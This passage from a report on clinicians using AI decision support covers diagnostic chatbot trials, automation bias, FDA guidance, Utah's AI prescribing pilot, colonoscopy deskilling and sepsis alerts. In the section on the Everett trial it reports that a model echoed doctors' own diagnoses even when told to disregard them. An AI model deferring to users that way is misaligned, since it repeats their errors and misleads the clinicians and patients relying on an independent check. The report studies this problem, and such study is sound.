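| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

CORA's right answers led to 104 more correct decisions, and its wrong answers led to 17 fewer. In the team accuracy formula, *r* was 0.90 and *c* was 0.34. On the questions that CORA got wrong, the doctors would have been right 52% of the time without it.

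These doctors fall mostly in the lower left zone. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, more often than the doctors were, but CORA, the doctor or both were right in 94%. Their errors overlapped somewhat, since the doctors working alone were wrong 48% of the time when CORA was wrong and 27% of the time when it was right.

The cited sources helped doctors accept good advice but made them worse at rejecting bad advice. Doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When their own first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and in 34% if they thought none did. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

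Those last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it raises doubts about the common advice that a chatbot should list its sources for doctors to check, because the doctors in this study did check them and were sometimes misled by doing so.

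### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi's group went on to test a remedy in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice looks without removing any option. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups received planted errors in three of them. One group also saw two cues when they opened the advice:

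1. A reminder gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that doctors would not start out expecting it to be always right.
2. A number and a coloured light then rated the advice on that particular case, based on the average of three language models from different families.

The registration reproduced in Syfrah (2026) defines the colours. Red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%. Green required 100% confidence from all three models, and a standard caution still appeared.

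Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the reminder and the light together, so either could have produced the gain.

The 7.6-point gain combines the effects on wrong and right advice, and a warning can easily raise scores on one while lowering them on the other. If the cues had no effect on the cases with correct advice, they raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed ones. If they instead made doctors slightly too suspicious and lowered scores by 2 points on the cases with correct advice, the gain on flawed cases would be 17.2 points, because (17.2 − 2)/2 = 7.6. In a clinic where only 10% of the advice was wrong, those gains and losses would cancel out almost exactly (0.1 × 17.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.08). Whether the cues are worth using therefore depends heavily on their effect when the advice is correct, which cannot be worked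 out from the overall score.

The light probably performed better on planted errors than it would in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's text, so three unaltered models had a good chance of disagreeing with it. When ChatGPT makes a real mistake, other models may make it too, and the light could then be green beside a wrong answer. The heatmap experiment in Milan had a similar weakness. The idea is still promising because models from different companies do seem to make partly different errors, but it needs to be tested on real errors.

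### Doctors with GPT-4 and with newer models

Early results suggested that doctors gained almost nothing from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial from late 2023 in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A later trial with 92 doctors, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that access to GPT-4 did improve decisions about tests and treatment.

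Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases a year later with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, then the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without it. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either score with AI help.

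Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement, but only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial, so experience may explain part of it. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their rise to 82% could also come from taking a second look at the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after that second look.

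Having doctors answer first is meant to keep their judgment independent, but in this trial it made the AI less independent, because doctors who went first pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. Language models tend to agree with their users, and this one did so even when instructed to disregard the doctor's view. An AI that copies the doctor's diagnoses also repeats the doctor's errors, which removes much of the reason for consulting it. The obvious solution is for the doctor and the AI to each answer before seeing the other's response.

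With the Madrid assistant, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, and consultations took about 11% longer. The comparison group had no reference sources, which makes the assistant look more useful, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. Cusacovich and colleagues also report a gain of 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of 8 on the easiest. But they defined difficulty by how often unassisted doctors failed, so a case that those doctors failed partly by bad luck would count as hard and then seem to improve with AI even if the AI had no effect.

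In the largest of the newer trials, 101 American generalists wrote management plans for real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The trial comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended), of which Rodman is a senior author. With GPT-5.4, the doctors did better than with conventional resources but worse than many AI systems alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left out good recommendations it gave them.

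Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better scores than either achieved. So here, too, the doctors and the model made different errors, and the doctors missed much of the possible benefit. But some of what they left out was advice to patients or follow-up, which the scoring counted as an omission even though a busy doctor may reasonably consider it too obvious to write down.

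Omissions also accounted for over 80% of the severe errors made by the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. A doctor who carefully checks every line of a plan can still miss a test that isn't in it. Following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

Few trials have tested chatbots on real patients, although clinics in Nairobi have tried an AI check during consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis, which specialists spent about 15 seconds reading. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients used the chatbot on their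 own.

Tao and colleagues found no sign that the specialists had copied the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had seen a report from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy reports wholesale, but a few wrong diagnoses carried over from the reports would change the notes too little for a classifier to detect. The reports also openly disagreed with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases, so the specialists had little wrong advice to resist.

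### When the model errs less often than the doctor

In the studies that tested doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI, the doctors with AI usually did better than doctors alone but no better than AI alone. The scores in the table use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
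| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (Llama 4) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Based on findings like these, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it tends to make the results worse. Their essay in the medical journal JAMA, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some parts of medicine by 2030.

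The dermatology counts partly support them. If the doctors had always accepted CORA's answers, they would have been right 644 times instead of 608. They caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors but ended up wrong on 67 questions that it had answered correctly, so they would have had to catch 67 errors to match its score.

But a hospital that removed the doctors would lose some correct answers. The same counts show that the doctor's own first answer was right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. A system that recorded both answers and sent disagreements to a second doctor could recover some of those 48. The meta-analysis measured how people have used AI so far, so its average doesn't rule out better ways of combining people and AI.

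Written cases also favour the AI, because someone has already questioned the patient, examined them and chosen the relevant facts. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that exchanging information with live users is a known weakness of these models. It adds that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. However, most of the models in these studies are already out of date, so the studies probably understate what AI can do now.

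As the model becomes more accurate, catching its errors becomes a weaker reason to involve a doctor. The doctor's main contribution is then more likely to be information the model lacks, such as what the patient's abdomen feels like or whether the patient will take the tablets. Checking still matters for measuring how often the model fails, but that requires a sample of cases in which the doctor answers before seeing the model's answer.

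### The US test of independent review

American law relies on the doctor's ability to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, sets out:

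1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. Mammography software therefore remains a device.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

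For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it did in tests. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its output. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it considers worse under time pressure. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is not.

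The guidance also relaxes the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for leaving unclear which decisions count as time-critical and for not addressing AI.

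The fourth criterion concerns whether a doctor can review the advice, but the trials show that this guarantees little. Qazi's doctors had training, reference sources and more than 12 minutes per case, and the chatbot's errors still made their performance much worse. Chanda's doctors had the sources in front of them. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also doesn't help with missing recommendations, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu's study. A better test would require makers to measure how often doctors catch the software's real errors and to publish the result. The guidance says that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no such standard.

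### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a different approach, in which doctors review the AI closely at first and then less and less. In October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to let its AI write first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

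| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The service starts at $4.99 a month, which presumably leaves little money for a doctor to approve every prescription indefinitely. The pilot lasts 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain state rules for the company but expressly does not endorse its AI. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

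Reducing review in stages makes sense if the early stages can reveal a dangerous error rate. If doctors find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, this upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that doctors notice every error. If they catch only a third, as the dermatologists did with CORA, the limits rise to about 9% and 2%.

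Acne is a sensible place to start, since most mistakes with skin creams should be mild and reversible. The same numbers would be much too weak as evidence for a drug that can kill. Utah could learn more from the same 500 patients if the reviewing doctors chose a treatment before they saw the AI's choice. They should also review some doctors' prescriptions in the same way, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI makes more mistakes than the doctors it replaces.

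## Colonoscopy in Poland and detection rates once the AI is switched off

Asking Utah's doctors to choose an acne treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a useful check only as long as they could still choose well unaided. The most direct evidence on whether doctors keep that ability comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that marks growths in the bowel, but kept it switched off on some days. On those days, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before the AI arrived. Later studies in Norway and Japan did not find the same loss, and the Polish data also fit other explanations, though many people cite them as proof that AI deskills doctors.

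### What the doctor looks for and what the AI marks

An adenoma is a benign polyp, or growth in the lining of the bowel, that can turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the wall while slowly withdrawing the tube. The doctor removes any suspicious polyps, and a laboratory determines which are adenomas.

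The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later, partly because removing an adenoma prevents it from becoming cancer. A high rate probably also reflects careful inspection in general. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* reports that doctors miss about 20–26% of adenomas, based on studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row.

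The AI draws a green box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and some products also sound an alert. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes polyps missed because they never appear on the screen from polyps missed because the doctor does not recognise them when they do. The green boxes help only with the second kind, so the doctor still has to bring every part of the colon wall into view.

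*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The American Gastroenterological Association nevertheless made no recommendation for or against the technology in 2025, because the evidence that it prevents cancer or deaths is still very weak.

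### The Polish before-and-after comparison

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial already under way. At the four clinics, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

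| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Most endoscopists did worse, and only four improved.

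Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the measured drop in detection was in ordinary adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the trials who had become used to it may have done unusually badly without it. In their data, the detection rate with AI was about 3 percentage points higher than the rate without it in the same months, but about 3 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced.

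### Other explanations for the fall

The low detection rate with the AI on is a problem for the deskilling explanation. In trials, AI raises detection by about a fifth, so doctors who started at 28.4% should have reached about 34%, but their rate was 25.3%. Deskilling could explain this only if the doctors had also become so much less careful with the AI on that the loss outweighed the AI's help.

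A simpler possibility is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Suppose the doctors were as skilled as before, but the change in patients lowered their unaided detection rate to 22.4%. The usual gain from AI would then have raised the rate to about 27%, not far from the 25.3% they achieved with AI. The results are therefore roughly consistent with the AI working normally and no doctor losing skill.

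The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered detection, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics began using the AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may well have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

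A heavier workload could also explain the drop in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the screening ones had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may hardly have changed. In the first period, the four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies, which looks more like a quota than a full count, although the paper describes including all eligible procedures. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

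Chance alone is unlikely to have caused the fall in detection (p = 0.009), but it may have made the fall uneven. The two clinics with the highest starting rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, while the other two fell by about 4 and 1. Clinics that do unusually well in one period tend to drop back in the next. But the same effect would normally raise rates at the clinics that started low, and detection fell at all four.

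Every endoscopist worked in both periods, so a change of staff cannot explain the result. A change in the patients or reduced effort on days without AI still could. Zhou adds that the paper leaves unclear whether the date determined which patients had a colonoscopy without AI.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI caused the fall in detection, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor may have lost the ability to recognise some adenomas, or may still have it but search less thoroughly. A trainee may never have acquired it. These problems need different remedies, and researchers could tell them apart with tests that the Polish study did not include.

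| | What is wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The doctor overlooks adenomas even when trying hard | Worse results than before on a test with recorded videos and no AI; slow recovery once the AI is gone |
| Less effort | The doctor could recognise the adenomas but searches less carefully | Normal results on the video test, but quicker withdrawal and less eye movement with real patients; fast recovery |
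| Skill never acquired | The trainee learned to look for boxes | Lower unaided detection than similar trainees taught without AI |

The Polish doctors seem more likely to have made less effort than to have lost skill. Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years, as Osmani also points out. They also kept in practice by doing nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI. They knew each day whether the AI was on, so they may have grown used to waiting for its box to appear.

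Eye-tracking gives this some support. According to Zhou, Troya and colleagues (2022) found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. But they measured this with the AI on, so the result does not show that the effect continues when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which people's detection got worse when they expected AI support.

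### Norway and Japan

The study closest to a repeat of the Polish one is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori was also a senior researcher on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp that they judged by eye to be at least 5 mm.

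| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland, and their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a fall from 28.3% to about 23% would still be consistent with the interval. A loss confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm would not appear in these results. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

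Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any harm may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, reduced effort would explain the harm better than lost skill would.

In Japan, however, doctors alternated between working with and without AI for three years without getting worse. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and compared 4,712 colonoscopies in matched patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving, even in the rooms without it. The others' unaided performance did not change significantly.

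This is good evidence that switching between AI and unaided work need not reduce detection. It is weaker evidence that the doctors learned anything from the AI, because people often improve over three years and the study had no group that never used AI. An otherwise favourable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by Henry and East, argues that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East* answers that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, large enough to see without a green box, so the patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That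 seems the better explanation, especially as the numbers of high-grade adenomas, one step short of cancer, were similar (79 and 72), but nobody has shown how the patients differed.

### The US Veterans Affairs study

A much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), tested whether making AI available improves detection in ordinary hospitals. It analysed over 334,000 colonoscopies in the hospital system for US military veterans, where randomly selected sites received the devices first.

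| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 42 sites that received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 sites that did not | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The gain relative to the other sites was about 5 points. Those hospitals had not received the devices, which largely addresses the suggestion that AI only looks good because it has weakened the doctors in the comparison group. The pooled trials found a larger gain of 8 points, so they may still have exaggerated the benefit somewhat. But the veterans' doctors could also leave the AI off, which would reduce its effect.

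The study cannot show what happened to unaided skill, because the researchers did not know which colonoscopies used AI. Dominitz and colleagues leave open whether deskilling occurred. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three-quarters of 124 endoscopists surveyed from the study said they used the AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. A quarter worried about relying on it too much. The hospital system has since decided to buy the devices for all its sites, so it will soon have no hospitals without them for comparison.

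### Trainees and other specialties

In the one direct comparison among these studies, doctors trained with AI detected more once it was switched off than doctors trained without it. Orzeszko and colleagues followed six new endoscopists in Poland, three from each group, through the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking. These results count against the concern that AI could harm trainees' skills more than those of experienced doctors, because trainees may learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps.

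This result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest, because it compares only three doctors with three others. Detection rates among trainees already range from 14% to 36%, so one talented or careless doctor could account for much of the gap. Still, the result suggests that AI could teach beginners by repeatedly pointing out polyps they would have overlooked.

AI could also teach doctors to judge a polyp's type by sight, because the laboratory later provides the right answer. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) report such an improvement in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, a conference abstract from Montreal.

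There is little evidence from other specialties. Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, only the Polish one measured how doctors performed without AI after a period of using it. The radiologists who followed the AI's wrong suggestions on mammograms showed automation bias while using it, but that isn't evidence of how well they would read without it. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

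### When unaided skill matters and how to keep it

Doctors need to work without AI if it fails, for example during a cyber-attack, if they move to a clinic that does not have it, or if their hospital stops using it. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried AI for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, and did not keep it.

An occasional outage would do little harm to patients as a whole. Suppose AI adds 5 points to detection when it is on, as in the veterans' hospitals, and its use lowers unaided detection by 6 points, as in Poland. If the AI is off for 5% of colonoscopies, average detection still rises by about 4.5 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 6). The losses would outweigh the gains only if the AI were off for more than about 45% of colonoscopies. But patients examined during an outage would still face the full 6-point drop, as would all patients of a doctor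 who moves to a clinic without AI.

Doctors' unaided skill also matters while the AI is running, because the AI does not mark every growth. In the veterans' hospitals, it did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancer. If doctors search less carefully because they expect the AI to mark growths for them, these lesions are the ones they are most likely to miss, and the adenoma detection rate would not reflect those misses.

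van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on bringing the whole bowel wall into view. They compare this to using a calculator. To keep the skills that doctors still need, they propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of detection with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, recommend similar sessions for trainees.

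The Polish and Japanese clinics had in effect already tried regular work without AI, with opposite results. The Polish doctors did 47% of the later colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those. If it fell because the doctors were making less effort, more days without AI would not help unless someone also checked how carefully they searched. A proper test would assign some doctors to use AI all the time and others to have regular days without it, then compare how well the two groups perform without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions.

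Keeping separate records of unaided colonoscopies is sensible but slow to reveal a problem. At a detection rate of about 50%, a hospital would need nearly 1,100 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and as many from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 6 percentage points. The average veterans' unit does about 1,550 colonoscopies a year. If it switched the AI off for a tenth of them, it would need seven years to collect enough unaided ones. Hospitals would have to pool their results or test doctors on recorded videos that contain known polyps. Tracking withdrawal times would show much sooner if doctors had started to search less carefully.

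## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals and an AI check in Nairobi clinics

An endoscopist is already looking at the bowel wall when the AI's green box appears, but a sepsis alert usually reaches a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, and the patient may be in another room. The nurse or doctor has to stop, open the patient's record and decide whether the warning is real.

In 2023, staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a medical-records company, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). Staff at five hospitals using another system, called TREWS, entered an assessment for 89% of alerts.

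### Why hospitals want an early warning

In sepsis, the body's reaction to a severe infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States each year, and cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

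Early sepsis is easy to miss because fever, a fast pulse and confusion also occur in many other illnesses. Software that rechecks every patient's record day and night could in principle detect it before busy ward staff do.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, using data already in the record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The figures in the table are derived from the study's published counts.

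| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Even most of the correct alerts were unnecessary, because doctors gave antibiotics in time to 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The alerts might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or about one in 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed also received antibiotics in time. By these figures, roughly 870 patients with sepsis were treated late, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

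Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the condition has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model scored 0.63 at Michigan, well below the company's figures. Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers thought Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to a hospital, but they did not accuse the company of a miscalculation.

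In a later analysis, researchers checked the model's scores for 77,000 patients (University of Michigan, 2024). When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score often reflected what the doctor already suspected.

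### The version that replaced it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test, covering 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers set each version's alert threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

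| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better. It also did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. The typical correct warning came 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the hospital. These results match Epic's own figures, which is unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the company's prediction models generally did worse in outside tests than in its own.

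But the results come from hospitals that had all trained the model on local data, and a hospital that doesn't may get worse results. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%.

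In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

The per-patient figures also overstate how well the alerts work for staff. In those figures, the model is counted as correct if a patient's score crosses the threshold at any point before sepsis, while a nurse has to judge one score at a time. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to 0.75–0.86, and only 2–4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Even with a 12-hour window, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis.

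### Why most of the alerts are false

Most alerts would be false even with a much better model, because most patients don't have sepsis. The table applies Wong and colleagues' results from two of the health systems to 1,000 patients in each.

| Of 1,000 patients | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 64 | 18 |
| Flagged, with sepsis (60%) | 38 | 11 |
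| Missed | 26 | 7 |
| Don't have sepsis | 936 | 982 |
| Specificity (share of those without sepsis not flagged) | 88% | 96% |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 112 | 39 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 25% | 22% |

(The study gives 26% and 20%; the differences come from rounding.)

MetroHealth's model made a false alarm for only 4% of patients without sepsis, a third of Oregon's rate. Its alerts were nevertheless slightly less likely to be right, because sepsis was much rarer there. In general, the share of flagged patients who have the condition is

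*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of all patients who have it, *s* is the share of those whom the model catches and *f* is the specificity. If 20% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, the same model would flag 120 patients correctly and 32 wrongly, and 79% of its alerts would be right.

A hospital can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but the model then misses more cases. The hospital can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were still inaccurate.

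*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of staff to stop responding when they receive many alerts and most are false. It is a common cause of underreliance, and it is understandable because each check takes time from patients who certainly need care. But if staff at MetroHealth responded to a random 13% of alerts, they would follow up only one or two of the 11 correct ones, and the model's accuracy would make little difference.

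Staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts by clicking on them, but they did not necessarily ignore the rest. A nurse may check the patient without clicking on the alert, or may already be treating the sepsis. Workload also partly explains the low rate, according to the paper that reports it.

### TREWS and the patients whose doctors responded quickly

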